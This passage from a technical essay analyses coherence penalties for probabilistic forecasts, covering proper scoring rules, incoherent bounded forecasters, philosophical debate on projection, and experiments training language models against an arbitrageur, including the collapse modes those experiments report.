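A designer can also be mistaken about which outcomes are possible. Suppose A has a 50% chance of winning an election, B has 40%, and a third candidate whom the designer has overlooked has 10%. The designer adds the penalty (q₁ + q₂ − 1)², which is 0.01 at the true probabilities because they sum to 0.9. At λ = 1, the forecaster does best by adding about 0.033 to each probability and reporting 0.533 and 0.433, which reduces the gap between the sum and 1 to a third of its size. As λ grows, the reports approach 0.55 and 0.45.

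This raises the expected Brier loss by only about 0.002, but each answer shifts in proportion to the probability the designer overlooked. If the third candidate had a 40% chance, the same penalty would add 0.133 to each answer.

Calculating an arbitrage penalty exactly doesn't solve the problem, because the calculation relies on the designer's list of possible worlds. If the list includes only candidates A and B, the linear program's solution is to buy half a unit on each for 0.45 in total. That position pays 0.5 if either wins, so the calculated guaranteed profit is 0.05. But the arbitrageur would lose 0.45 if the third candidate won, so the expected profit at the true probabilities is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.

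The designer can correct the penalty by adding a question about "anyone else" and requiring the three answers to sum to one. Alternatively, the designer can keep the two questions and penalize only a sum above one, with max(0, q₁ + q₂ − 1)². Andrews's method of building events from a list of mutually exclusive outcomes avoids the error only if the list also covers every possibility.

Near-paraphrases cause similar errors. "Will the minister resign by June?" and "Will the minister leave office by June?" look equivalent, but a minister can also be dismissed. If the honest answers are 0.3 and 0.4, a penalty on their difference at λ = 0.5 changes them to 0.325 and 0.375. The correct penalty applies only when the first answer exceeds the second. If designers have a language model write the related questions, as Yuan and colleagues did, they therefore need to check the stated relations.

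Listing too many possible worlds is safer than listing too few, because an extra world can hide a real inconsistency but cannot make an honest forecast look inconsistent. In one of Dragonevskiy's training experiments, half of the bets available to the arbitrageur rested on false relations, such as treating a statement and the negation of an unrelated one as opposites. The program allowed all four combinations of true and false for these pairs, so no bet on them could guarantee a profit.

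### Testing a penalty at the true probabilities

Before using a penalty, a designer should calculate its value at the true probabilities in a case where they are known. It is not enough to check that the penalty is zero when the answers agree perfectly, because every faulty penalty in this section passes that test.

For relations between events, the designer can start by checking a linear condition against each possible outcome. A coherent belief is a weighted average of outcomes, so a linear condition that holds for every outcome also holds for every coherent belief. In the election, the condition that the probabilities of A and B sum to 1 fails when neither wins, because the outcome is (0, 0) and the penalty is (0 + 0 − 1)² = 1. A single past election won by a third candidate is enough to reject the condition.

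Checking outcomes does not detect the problems with wordings and dates, because a question has the same outcome however and whenever someone asks it. The honest answers differ because the evidence differs. For wordings, the designer can take a set of resolved questions and compare how often the events happened under each version. If the frequencies are 70% and 30%, truthful reports incur a disagreement penalty of 0.16. For dates, a simulation with known probabilities is enough. In the debate example, the average squared update is 0.16, while the square of the average update is zero.

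## A forecaster whose own beliefs are incoherent

The proofs that a coherence penalty keeps honesty optimal assume a forecaster with coherent beliefs, which Andrews and Sarkar's tests suggest language models often lack. A *bounded forecaster*, a person or model with limited computation, may hold beliefs p outside the coherent set C. The usual coherence penalties then reward misreporting at any weight. Under the Brier score, however, the misreport has a lower loss than the truthful answers in every possible world.

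### What an expected loss means for incoherent beliefs

Take a forecaster who believes (0.6, 0.6) in the two-candidate race. Each probability on its own determines an expected Brier loss for its event, and adding the two gives

‖q − p‖² + Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

as before. The derivation never required p to be coherent, because each event's term uses only that event's probability. The unique minimum is still at q = p, so "truthful" keeps a clear meaning: the forecaster gives the answer that it would give to each question alone.

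But this sum is not a forecast of the loss that the forecaster will actually incur.

| Report | Expected loss, event by event | Actual loss, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The forecaster expects its truthful answers to beat (0.5, 0.5) by 0.02, and they are certain to lose to it by 0.02.

An ordinary expectation avoids this by weighting possible worlds, but the weights must sum to one, and an incoherent p does not provide such weights. Suppose the forecaster believes (0.9, 0.3). Its belief about A gives the two worlds weights of 0.9 and 0.1, while its belief about B gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing both beliefs by their total of 1.2 gives 0.75 and 0.25. Each choice produces a valid expected loss, and the best reports are (0.9, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.75, 0.25) respectively. All three are coherent, so none matches what the forecaster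 believes. An expectation over worlds is therefore undefined until someone chooses how to turn p into a distribution, and that choice determines what the forecaster should report.

Joyce describes the same difficulty in terms of estimates. A coherent forecaster can estimate how many of several statements are true by adding up its probabilities. The forecaster at (0.6, 0.6) knows that exactly one candidate will win, yet its probabilities add up to 1.2, so it is unclear which estimate its beliefs support. For a single statement, however, Joyce holds that a rational believer's best estimate of its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) equals their degree of belief in it, even if their beliefs as a whole are incoherent. That principle supports the event-by-event calculation, but his definition of strict propriety covers only coherent beliefs.

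### The best report under a squared penalty

Write π(p) for the projection of p, and let the penalty be λ times the squared distance from q to C. Apart from a constant, the forecaster minimizes

‖q − p‖² + λ‖q − c‖²,

where c is the coherent point closest to q. Since c is itself the point that makes the second term smallest, one can minimize over q and c together. For a fixed c, this is a reference penalty with c as the reference, so the best report is (p + λc)/(1 + λ) and the remaining loss is ‖p − c‖² × λ/(1 + λ). That loss is smallest when c = π(p), which gives

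q = (p + λπ(p))/(1 + λ).

If the forecaster's belief p is coherent, it equals its projection π(p), and the formula gives p as the optimal report. Truthful reporting is not optimal for any λ above zero if p is incoherent. The optimal report is then a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the way from p to π(p), as if π(p) were another model's answer.

At λ = 1, the forecaster who believes (0.6, 0.6) reports (0.55, 0.55). Calculated event by event from its own beliefs, its expected Brier loss rises from 0.48 to 0.485, but the penalty falls by more, from 0.02 to 0.005. The actual Brier loss falls from 0.52 to 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, whoever wins.

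### Why the Brier loss falls in every world

This improvement does not depend on the symmetry of the example or on the squared distance. Let V be any convex penalty that is never negative and is zero on C, and let q minimize ‖q − p‖² + λV(q). Then in every possible world w,

‖q − w‖² ≤ ‖p − w‖² − ‖p − q‖² − λV(q).

To prove it, move the report a small step from q toward w, to q + t(w − q). Because V is convex and zero at w, the penalty after the step is at most (1 − t)V(q). The squared distance to p changes by 2t(q − p)·(w − q) + t²‖w − q‖². Since q is already the minimum, the step can't reduce the total, so

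2t(q − p)·(w − q) + t²‖w − q‖² − tλV(q) ≥ 0.

Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves

2(q − p)·(w − q) ≥ λV(q).

Finally, write p − w as (p − q) + (q − w) and expand the square:

‖p − w‖² = ‖p − q‖² + ‖q − w‖² + 2(q − p)·(w − q).

The last term is at least λV(q), and rearranging gives the result.

In the example at λ = 1, ‖p − q‖² and V(q) are both 0.005, so the inequality guarantees an improvement of 0.01. The actual improvement is 0.015.

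The improvement is strict whenever q differs from p, which is always the case if V(p) is positive. A convex penalty that is positive at p and zero at π(p) must decrease from p toward π(p), so a short enough step in that direction benefits the forecaster whatever the penalty's weight.

When the accuracy term is the Brier score, the result covers the capped betting penalty G and both versions of Paleka and colleagues' M for unconditional questions, because all three are convex. It does not cover Paleka and colleagues' checks on conditional probabilities, because the consistent answers to conditional questions do not form a convex set.

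The proof uses only one property of C, that V is zero at each world that can happen. The guarantee therefore holds if a designer checks only some of the logical relations among fifty events, but not if the designer imposes a false one. In the election with an overlooked third candidate, the penalty moved the best report from the truthful (0.5, 0.4) to about (0.533, 0.433). If the third candidate wins, that change raises the Brier loss from 0.41 to about 0.47.

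### Other scoring rules

The proof above relies on an identity for squared distances. For other continuous, strictly proper rules that add up a loss for each event, Predd and colleagues base their theorem on a similar inequality for the projection. Let d(y, x) be the extra loss that someone with belief y expects from reporting x.

 The projection π is the coherent belief for which d(π, p) is smallest, and in every world

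d(w, π) ≤ d(w, p) − d(π, p).

So π has a lower loss than p whatever happens, by at least d(π, p). Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, shows that such a coherent alternative also exists for rules that score the whole forecast at once instead of adding up a loss for each event.

These theorems compare an incoherent forecast with a fully coherent one. They do not determine what a forecaster reports when it minimizes a score plus a penalty. That forecaster minimizes d(p, q) plus the penalty, with its belief p as the first argument, whereas the projection minimizes d(c, p), with p as the second. The order makes no difference for squared distances, but it does for other rules. Under the logarithmic score, the belief (0.9, 0.3) projects to about (0.82, 0.18), but a very large λ drives the report toward (0.8, 0.2). Both still have a lower loss than (0.9, 0.3) in both worlds.

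The logarithmic score passes this test because its loss is convex in the reported probability. For a smooth strictly proper rule, the slope of the loss at report q is h(q)(q − w), where h is a function that is positive between 0 and 1. Joyce credits an equivalent formula to Schervish. The slope of the event-by-event expected loss is then h(q)(q − p), and the same small step toward w gives

Σh(qᵢ)(qᵢ − pᵢ)(wᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ λV(q).

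The left side is also the slope of the actual loss at q in the direction of p, multiplied by the distance to p. A convex loss rises by at least that much between q and p, so

S(q, w) ≤ S(p, w) − λV(q).

Without convexity, the penalty can do harm. One of Joyce's examples of a strictly proper rule has a loss of (1 − q)³ if the event happens and (3q² − 2q³)/2 if it does not. The second loss rises more slowly as q approaches 1, so it isn't convex. The table shows the losses for a forecaster who believes (0.95, 0.3) in the two-candidate race.

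| Report | Loss if A wins | Loss if B wins |
|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.3), the truthful answers | 0.108 | 0.839 |
| (0.76, 0.24), the limit as λ grows | 0.086 | 0.866 |
| (0.744, 0.256), the projection under this rule | 0.098 | 0.830 |

The projection improves on the truthful answers in both worlds, as the theorem guarantees, but the heavily penalized report is worse than the truthful one if B wins. A designer who wants a guaranteed improvement should therefore use the Brier or logarithmic score, or compute the projection separately.

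### Squared and kinked penalties

Under the squared penalty, the report keeps a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the original gap and never becomes exactly coherent, because the penalty's slope shrinks to zero as the report approaches C. The capped betting penalty G, the Dutch-book profit on bets totaling one unit, has a kink at C. In the two-candidate race, G equals |q₁ + q₂ − 1|/2, so its slope stays constant as the report approaches C.

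Suppose the forecaster lowers both answers from 0.6 by d. The expected Brier loss rises by 2d² and the weighted penalty falls by λd, so the best reduction is d = λ/4 until both answers reach 0.5, at λ = 0.4.

| λ | Each answer, squared distance | Each answer, Dutch-book penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.591 | 0.575 |
| 0.2 | 0.583 | 0.550 |
| 0.4 | 0.571 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.520 | 0.500 |

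The weight λ needed for exact coherence grows with the gap. If two answers sum to 1 + s, the required λ is 2s, so a forecaster whose answers sum to 1.5 becomes coherent only when λ reaches 1.

The kinked penalty entirely removes small inconsistencies and takes a fixed amount off large ones, while the squared penalty shrinks every inconsistency by the same proportion. At λ = 0.2, answers that sum to 1.6 move to 1.5 under either penalty. Answers that sum to 1.1 move to a coherent sum of 1 under the kinked penalty, but only to about 1.083 under the squared one.

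When the kinked penalty makes reports exactly coherent, the reader loses information about what forecasters believe. At λ = 0.4, forecasters who believe (0.6, 0.6), (0.55, 0.55) and (0.5, 0.5) all report (0.5, 0.5), so the reader can't tell them apart. Under the squared penalty, a reader who knows λ can multiply the remaining gap by 1 + λ and recover the original beliefs.

### Whether to adopt the nearest coherent answers

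Philosophers disagree about whether a guaranteed improvement settles what a bounded forecaster should report. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek discusses an example from Easwaran and Fitelson. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but he gives both heads and tails a probability of 0.2. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.5 for each.

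| Joshua's answers for heads and tails | Loss if heads | Loss if tails | Expected loss at the known chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The projection improves Joshua's score however the coin lands, but (0.2, 0.8) is a much better forecast given what he knows. Switching to (0.2, 0.8) isn't guaranteed to improve his score, because it does worse than his current answers if the coin lands heads. The coherent reports that beat (0.2, 0.2) however the coin lands all give heads a probability between about 0.417 and 0.583.

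In a 2013 paper that Konek quotes, Joyce concludes that Joshua should not adopt any of the forecasts that are certain to beat his own. Joshua can infer from their existence that something is wrong with his answers, but not how to fix them. He should go back to his evidence, which shows that the mistake is in his answer about tails.

Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* defends a more favorable view of the projection. As Konek summarizes it, an incoherent thinker can always move toward coherence in a way that is guaranteed to increase accuracy and also reduces the size of the Dutch book against them. By a measure from Schervish and colleagues that agrees with G here, Joshua's loss per unit staked falls steadily from 0.3 at (0.2, 0.2) to zero at (0.5, 0.5). The best report under the squared penalty lies on this path. Staffel's argument gives bounded forecasters a reason to become more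 coherent even if they never become fully coherent.

Konek accepts the claim about accuracy but objects to treating a smaller Dutch book as a practical benefit. Suppose Joshua must choose between two bets. The safe bet pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, while the risky bet costs him 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The risky bet is better whenever the probability of heads is below 1/3, and at the true chance of 0.2 it is worth 4.6 on average, against 3.8 for the safe one. If Joshua uses his answer about heads, he correctly picks the risky bet. As he moves toward (0.5, 0.5), that answer passes 1/3 and he switches to the safe bet, which is worse. His answer about tails never reaches 2/3, the threshold above which he would choose the risky bet. A squared penalty at λ = 1 is enough to cause the switch, since it moves both answers to 0.35.

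This is consistent with the Brier guarantee, which concerns the total loss on both answers, not the result of one decision. Konek notes that strictly proper scores can also measure how well probabilities guide action across many decisions. He shows that if the scores for accuracy and for guidance are similar enough, some way of becoming more coherent is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and guidance.

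Konek and Staffel also disagree less than it may seem. Konek agrees that moving toward (0.5, 0.5) would be reasonable if Joshua knew nothing about the coin and had no reason to trust one answer more than the other. Staffel does not offer the projection as general advice on how to revise beliefs. The nearest coherent answers are a sensible default unless the forecaster can tell which of its answers is wrong, in which case it should use that knowledge.

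A developer can build some of that knowledge into the projection by giving more weight to the more reliable answers. Predd and colleagues point out that their theorem still holds if each event has its own scoring rule, which allows this weighting. If errors in Joshua's answer about heads count nine times as much as errors in his answer about tails, the nearest coherent report is (0.26, 0.74). Its expected unweighted loss at the known chance is about 0.327, close to the best possible 0.32. The projection now lowers the weighted loss however the coin lands, but the unweighted loss rises from 0.68 to about 1.10 if it lands heads.

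### When coherence is costly or out of reach

The argument for reporting raw answers starts from the claim in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that bounded thinkers often have to give up some accuracy to become more coherent. For example, a forecaster might use polls for one question and economic data for another because each method works best on its own topic. Using a single method throughout would remove many of the contradictions between the answers but make some answers less accurate.

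Improving even a single method can make it produce contradictions. A simple rule for judging which of two cities is larger is to go through a list of clues, such as whether the city has an airport, and stop at the first clue that separates them. This rule never produces a cycle. A more cautious version continues until one city leads by two clues, so it is less vulnerable to a single misleading clue. But the paper constructs three cities for which the cautious version judges A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. The paper argues that the cautious version is likely to be more accurate, but does not test this on data.

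The tradeoff concerns the choice of method, and projection happens after the methods have produced their answers. A forecaster can use polls for one question and economic data for another, then project the results. If the forecaster has the logical relations right, projection cannot increase the total Brier loss, and the only remaining drawback is the computation it requires.

A forecaster may be unable to give coherent probabilities for mathematical questions. For example, whether some very distant decimal digit of π is a 7 has a fixed answer, so only one world is possible, and the only coherent probability is 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 otherwise. A forecaster that has not calculated the digit can sensibly report 0.1, but computing the distance from that report to C would require knowing whether the digit is a 7.

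*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) replaces coherence with a standard that a bounded forecaster can meet. The standard requires that no trader with limited computation can make unlimited profits from the forecaster's probabilities while risking only a limited amount. The probabilities may be incoherent at any given time and become coherent only in the limit. Reporting 0.1 for the distant digit is therefore acceptable if no quick calculation would have exposed a systematic error.

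A training penalty can follow the same idea by covering only relations that take little computation to check. For instance, the probabilities of the ten possible values of the digit should sum to one. If the penalty applies only to their sum, a forecaster can give each digit 0.1 without being penalized. The Brier guarantee still applies because the penalty is zero in the one possible world.

### Coherence after new evidence

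Incoherent beliefs also make it harder to judge how a forecaster responds to new evidence. The standard rule for learning is *conditionalization*, which replaces each probability with the probability conditional on that evidence. De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that this rule is not defined for incoherent starting beliefs. They extend one of the main betting arguments for the rule to get a standard for updating plans that applies whether or not the forecaster starts out coherent.

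Babic raises another objection to ranking forecasters by their degree of incoherence. The ranking may reflect luck, because Bayesian updating can make an incoherent forecaster less coherent, depending on the evidence. Suppose a forecaster believes (0.9, 0.3) in the two-candidate race and applies Bayes' rule to each answer separately. A new poll result is four times as likely if one candidate wins than if the other does.

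| Poll result | Updated answers | Sum | Squared distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poll | (0.9, 0.3) | 1.20 | 0.020 |
| Favors A | (0.973, 0.097) | 1.07 | 0.002 |
| Favors B | (0.692, 0.632) | 1.32 | 0.052 |

The forecaster treats both results the same way, but its incoherence falls by almost 90% after one and more than doubles after the other. Developers comparing two models on a coherence penalty should therefore give both models the same evidence and average the penalty over many questions.

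### Collecting both the raw and the adjusted answers

Raw answers show where the forecaster is confused, and their Brier loss does not measure the value of that information. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance, the reader learns that it has not compared the two questions and may want to ask it again. Projection changes the answers to (0.5, 0.5), which a forecaster with a well-considered view of an even race would also give. In Joshua's case, projecting (0.2, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) would hide a mistake that the raw answers would prompt someone to look for.

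A developer can collect both the forecaster's raw answers and a coherent forecast. The Brier score grades the raw answers with no penalty, and a program then computes the projection for anyone who wants a coherent forecast. Truthful answers remain uniquely optimal when the expected score is calculated event by event, and the projection still has a lower total Brier loss than the raw answers in every world.

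This works only if the developer scores the raw answers. If the developer scores only the projection, the forecaster who believes (0.6, 0.6) receives the same loss for reporting (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.6) or (0.7, 0.7), because all three have the same projection. Truthful reporting is still optimal, but so are other reports, so the raw answers are no longer a reliable sign of confusion.

Projection also needs answers to several related questions. If a user asks only whether A will win, the program has nothing to adjust unless it also asks about B, which adds computation to each forecast. A penalty during training shifts that extra computation to the developer, since the model can learn to give answers that fit together even when each user asks only one question.

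## Training against an arbitrageur with and without an accuracy anchor

An arbitrage penalty depends only on a model's answers, so a developer can apply it to questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, where it is the entire objective.

### Questions with a penalty but no score

Without a scoring rule, the consistency penalty gives all coherent reports the same loss. If the only loss for a question and its complement is λ(q₁ + q₂ − 1)², a forecaster who believes (0.9, 0.1) can report (0.2, 0.8) with zero loss. Truthful reporting still minimizes the loss, so the objective is proper, but it is no longer strictly proper because other reports do equally well.

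Scoring one of the two answers fixes the other, but larger sets of questions leave more freedom. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, the forecaster believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the Brier score covers only the first candidate. The added loss is

(q₁ − 0.5)² + λ(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ − 1)²,

which is zero whenever q₁ = 0.5 and the other two answers sum to 0.5. The reports (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) are as good as the honest one. Scoring a second candidate fixes all three answers. With n candidates, the score has to cover n − 1 of them to guarantee a unique optimum.

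When several reports tie for the lowest loss, the result of training depends on where the model starts and how the algorithm updates it. For example, if gradient descent adjusts the two answers (0.7, 0.5) directly, it subtracts the same amount from each and stops at (0.6, 0.4), whatever the truth is.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) ran into such a tie in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. To find what a language model knows, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, without any labels. The probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation had to sum to one. Since answering 0.5 to everything satisfies that condition, they added the square of the smaller probability to the loss. For the answers (q, 1 − q), this term is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1. It suits settled facts, but a forecaster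 who honestly reports 0.6 would incur a penalty of 0.16 and could reduce it by exaggerating.

The extra term rules out 0.5 but not confident errors. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss using any yes-or-no property of the questions, if it gives each statement 1 or 0 according to that property and gives its negation the opposite value. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews. The probe was meant to detect whether each review was positive, but its accuracy fell to chance. In many of the 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting values, it identified the added word perfectly instead.

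### Penalizing a model without scoring the same statements

Dragonevskiy trained language models against an arbitrageur that can bet on at most two statements at a time. This restriction keeps the calculation cheap. Checking a long list of logically related answers for coherence is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, but the best bet on two answers has a simple formula. With stakes totaling one unit, the guaranteed profit is |q₁ + q₂ − 1|/2 for a statement and its negation, and |q₁ − q₂|/2 for one statement in two formats. The formats were a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The model minimized

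task loss + λ × guaranteed profit,

where the task loss was the logarithmic score on real-world facts with known answers. In the first experiment, the statements that the arbitrageur bet on had no score of their own.

Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 1,000 steps with λ = 1 and repeated the run with four random seeds. Dragonevskiy also trained four control models on the same data with the task loss alone. The table gives the results on new questions. The last row covers chains of comparisons, in which the prompt gives facts such as "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" and the model has to compare A with C.

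| | Before training | Task loss only | Task loss and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit, statement and negation | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Mean profit across formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

The penalty almost eliminated contradictions between statements and their negations, which the task loss alone had made worse. The four runs differed widely, so the averages in the last column do not describe a typical run. One run had a median negation profit of 0.006, 85.5% accuracy on facts and 97.5% on chains, so it became coherent without losing accuracy. In two others, accuracy on chains fell to chance.

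Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. Some models gave every statement a probability of about 0.5, while others gave extreme answers that agreed with one another but no longer tracked the truth. Both fit the theory, because (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all have zero penalty. The three unsuccessful runs still averaged about 77% on facts, so the damage was greatest on the chains of comparisons, which the task loss did not cover.

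Rewards for agreement can also make a model confidently wrong. One common method samples several answers to a mathematics problem and rewards those that match the majority. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way. At first its accuracy matched that of a model trained on correct answers, but later it fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they could find, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

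Their analysis traces this to the reward, which can multiply the odds of the majority answer by up to e^(1/β) in each round, where β is the weight of a KL penalty. At β = 1, an answer with a 60% share can rise to 80% after one round and 92% after two, whether or not it is correct. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging the model to explore cannot correct a wrong majority if the exploration treats all answers alike, because it leaves the order of their probabilities unchanged. Unlike the majority reward, an arbitrage penalty has no built-in preference for certainty, so it also allows a collapse to 0.5.

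### Adding a Brier anchor

In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy added an anchor, 0.5(q − t)², for statements in the bets whose truth value t was known. The negation of a true statement had a target of 0. Statements about fictional things had no anchor because Dragonevskiy considered 0.5 the honest answer to them. The main comparison used λ = 0.3 and ten seeds for both the anchored model and the control. Four further runs used λ = 1.

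| | Task loss only | Anchor and penalty, λ = 0.3 | Anchor and penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit, statement and negation | 0.282 | 0.0015 | 0.0003 |
| Mean profit across formats | 0.116 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| Accuracy on facts | 83.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 94.0% | 91.4% | 95.1% |

Eight of the ten main runs were stable, the minimum that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. One of the other two had clearly deteriorated, and the other scored 84.0% on chains, below the required 85%. The anchored models were 1.6 percentage points more accurate on facts than the control, but accuracy varied by about 3 points between runs, so this is not good evidence of a gain.

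Coherence also improved on a rule the arbitrageur did not bet on, that if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. The average profit from violations of this rule was 0.0036 before training, 0.020 in the control and 0.0015 in the main anchored runs. Training on facts alone made the model less coherent on statements it was not trained to relate, and the penalty prevented this.

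The anchor may not be the only reason for the greater stability. Dragonevskiy also began testing each model every 200 steps and keeping the version with the lowest sum of its error rate on facts and its profits on each of the two kinds of bet. This rule can discard a collapsed model even if the objective does nothing to prevent collapse. The runs at λ = 1 show that the lower weight was not essential, but no run combined the penalty and the selection rule without the anchor.

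The selection test also seems to have been easier than the final test. The sum fell to 0.003 in the validation records, which requires at least 99.7% accuracy on the validation facts. Accuracy on the final test was about 85%.

A further set of runs kept the anchor and removed the penalty. The anchor alone reduced the median negation profit from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the penalty reduced it to 0.0015. The anchor alone did not reduce the mean cross-format profit, which was 0.137, compared with 0.116 in the control and 0.041 with the penalty added. A model that fitted the anchor perfectly would give the true answer in both formats, so its cross-format profit would be zero. The models fell short of this on new statements, and adding the penalty made their answers more consistent than the accuracy terms alone had.

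### Other models and a learned arbitrageur

The same settings worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B, which has about five times as many parameters. The median negation profit fell from 0.118 in the control to zero, and the cross-format profit fell from 0.059 to 0.030. But one of the four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability requirement. The other two had fact accuracies of 78.9% and 82.9%. Plain task training also had problems, as the selection rule ranked the untrained model above every later version in two of the four control runs.

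Dragonevskiy then lowered λ to 0.15 and, separately, raised the anchor's weight from 0.5 to 0.8, with two runs per setting. All four new runs avoided collapse, with accuracies of 76% to 80% on facts and at least 98% on chains. Both changes give accuracy more weight relative to consistency. A model that could fit every true answer exactly would have the same optimum at either setting, so the improvement suggests, though on thin evidence, that the weights affect where limited training ends up.

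Six anchored runs on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, gave a similar result. Fact accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% in the control, and five of the six runs were stable. The median negation profit rounded to zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. Since the profit on a negation pair cannot exceed 0.5, a median near zero and a mean of 0.076 are consistent with complete contradictions in about 15% of the pairs and none in the rest.

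Some of the consistency also depended on the wording. The negations in training used the phrase "it is not the case that". When they used "it is false that" instead, the arbitrageur's median profit against the trained Phi models rose from almost zero to 0.005, still far below the 0.126 against the control on the new wording.

So far, the arbitrageur had information about which bets were valid. Andrews had suggested using a second model to propose new test problems based on earlier results, and Dragonevskiy tested a limited version of this idea on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A small neural network divided one unit of stakes among eight bets, four based on real logical relations and four on false ones. Its inputs were the model's answers and superficial text features, such as negation words, with no information about which bets were valid.

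The network learned to put 75% of its stakes on the valid bets, up from about 50% at the start. The language model trained against it had a median negation profit of zero and 83.6% accuracy on facts. Its accuracy on chains was 73.5%, compared with 91.4% for the anchored model trained against the exact arbitrageur. The network chose its bets from a prepared list, which is much easier than finding contradictions in ordinary text.

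### Coherence through overconfidence

Before training, Dragonevskiy measured the median guaranteed profit over several kinds of relation. It was 0.024 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model seemed almost perfectly coherent, but it was nearly certain about almost everything.

The measure of confidence was 1 − H(q)/H(0.5), where H is entropy. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and 1 at certainty. The 7B model scored close to 1 on almost every kind of statement, including those about fictional things. The tenth percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the relation. A score of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 95% or 5%.

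The median can be misleading when a model is extremely confident, because extreme answers easily satisfy many relations. A model that answers "certainly true" to everything passes checks on paraphrases, conjunctions and chains of comparisons, and fails only on negations. For statements about mountain heights and river lengths, the 7B model's median profit was 0.43 on negations and 0.48 on paraphrases, out of a maximum of 0.5. The model therefore often gave contradictory answers with near certainty.

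SmolLM3-3B, a model from another developer, was much more confident about real things than about fictional ones, as one would expect if its confidence reflected knowledge. Developers can use the same comparison to check whether a coherent model is merely overconfident. Dragonevskiy measured the models as released, so the results do not show whether training against the arbitrageur worsens overconfidence.

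### Whether the penalty costs accuracy

Dragonevskiy argues that an arbitrage penalty does not trade off against accuracy "at the optimum", because projecting incoherent answers onto the coherent set lowers their total Brier loss in every possible world. Dragonevskiy extends the argument to partial checks, such as those on pairs of statements, by projecting onto a larger convex set that still contains every possible world.

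The inequality is correct and doesn't require an anchor. But it compares a set of answers with its own projection, whereas training produces a different model. If the score covers every question and the model can represent any report, the true probabilities minimize both the score and the penalty, so there is no tradeoff here either. The first experiment did not meet these conditions, because the traded statements were not scored.

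Gradient descent may not reach the projection, even where the projection would lower the Brier loss. A language model usually produces a probability q through its log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). If training can adjust the log-odds of two answers separately, and the penalty depends only on the sum of their probabilities, then with small steps each probability moves at a rate proportional to [q(1 − q)]². For example, if the model assigns 0.95 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, the second probability initially moves about 28 times as fast as the first. They end at about (0.89, 0.11), while the projection is (0.725, 0.275).

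| Answers | Brier loss if the statement is true | Brier loss if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Start, (0.95, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Projection, (0.725, 0.275) | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Gradient descent, (0.89, 0.11) | 0.02 | 1.59 |

The projection lowers both losses by about 0.10. Gradient descent instead makes the uncertain answer agree with the confident one, which helps if the confident answer is right and hurts considerably if it is wrong. This may be one way a penalized model reaches extreme answers that are consistent but false. Scoring both answers would create an incentive to correct the confident one.

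In a real model, the same weights also produce all the answers, so an update for one question can change many others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces collapse in training without labels to this coupling. Removing the update direction that the problems shared prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. A proof that considers each report separately does not account for this effect.

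Yuan and colleagues warn that even projection can make forecasting systems less accurate. This can happen when a benchmark scores only some of the projected answers.

### Five proper scores, five different forecasters

An objective can have the right optimum and still produce a worse model after limited training. Turtel and colleagues show this without a consistency penalty. They compared five strictly proper scores, using the same starting model, data, optimizer and number of steps for each. Each run had 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight sampled forecasts per question. The questions came from news stories and had horizons of 7 to 90 days.

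Three of the scores were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), and higher is better. The other two came from the beta family, in which a weight function w determines how costly errors are in each part of the probability range. For a belief p and a report q, the extra expected loss is

∫ from p to q of (t − p)w(t) dt.

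A constant weight gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on low probabilities, while Beta(8,8) concentrates it near 0.5. These are the results on the 965 held-out questions, with lower numbers better in the first three columns:

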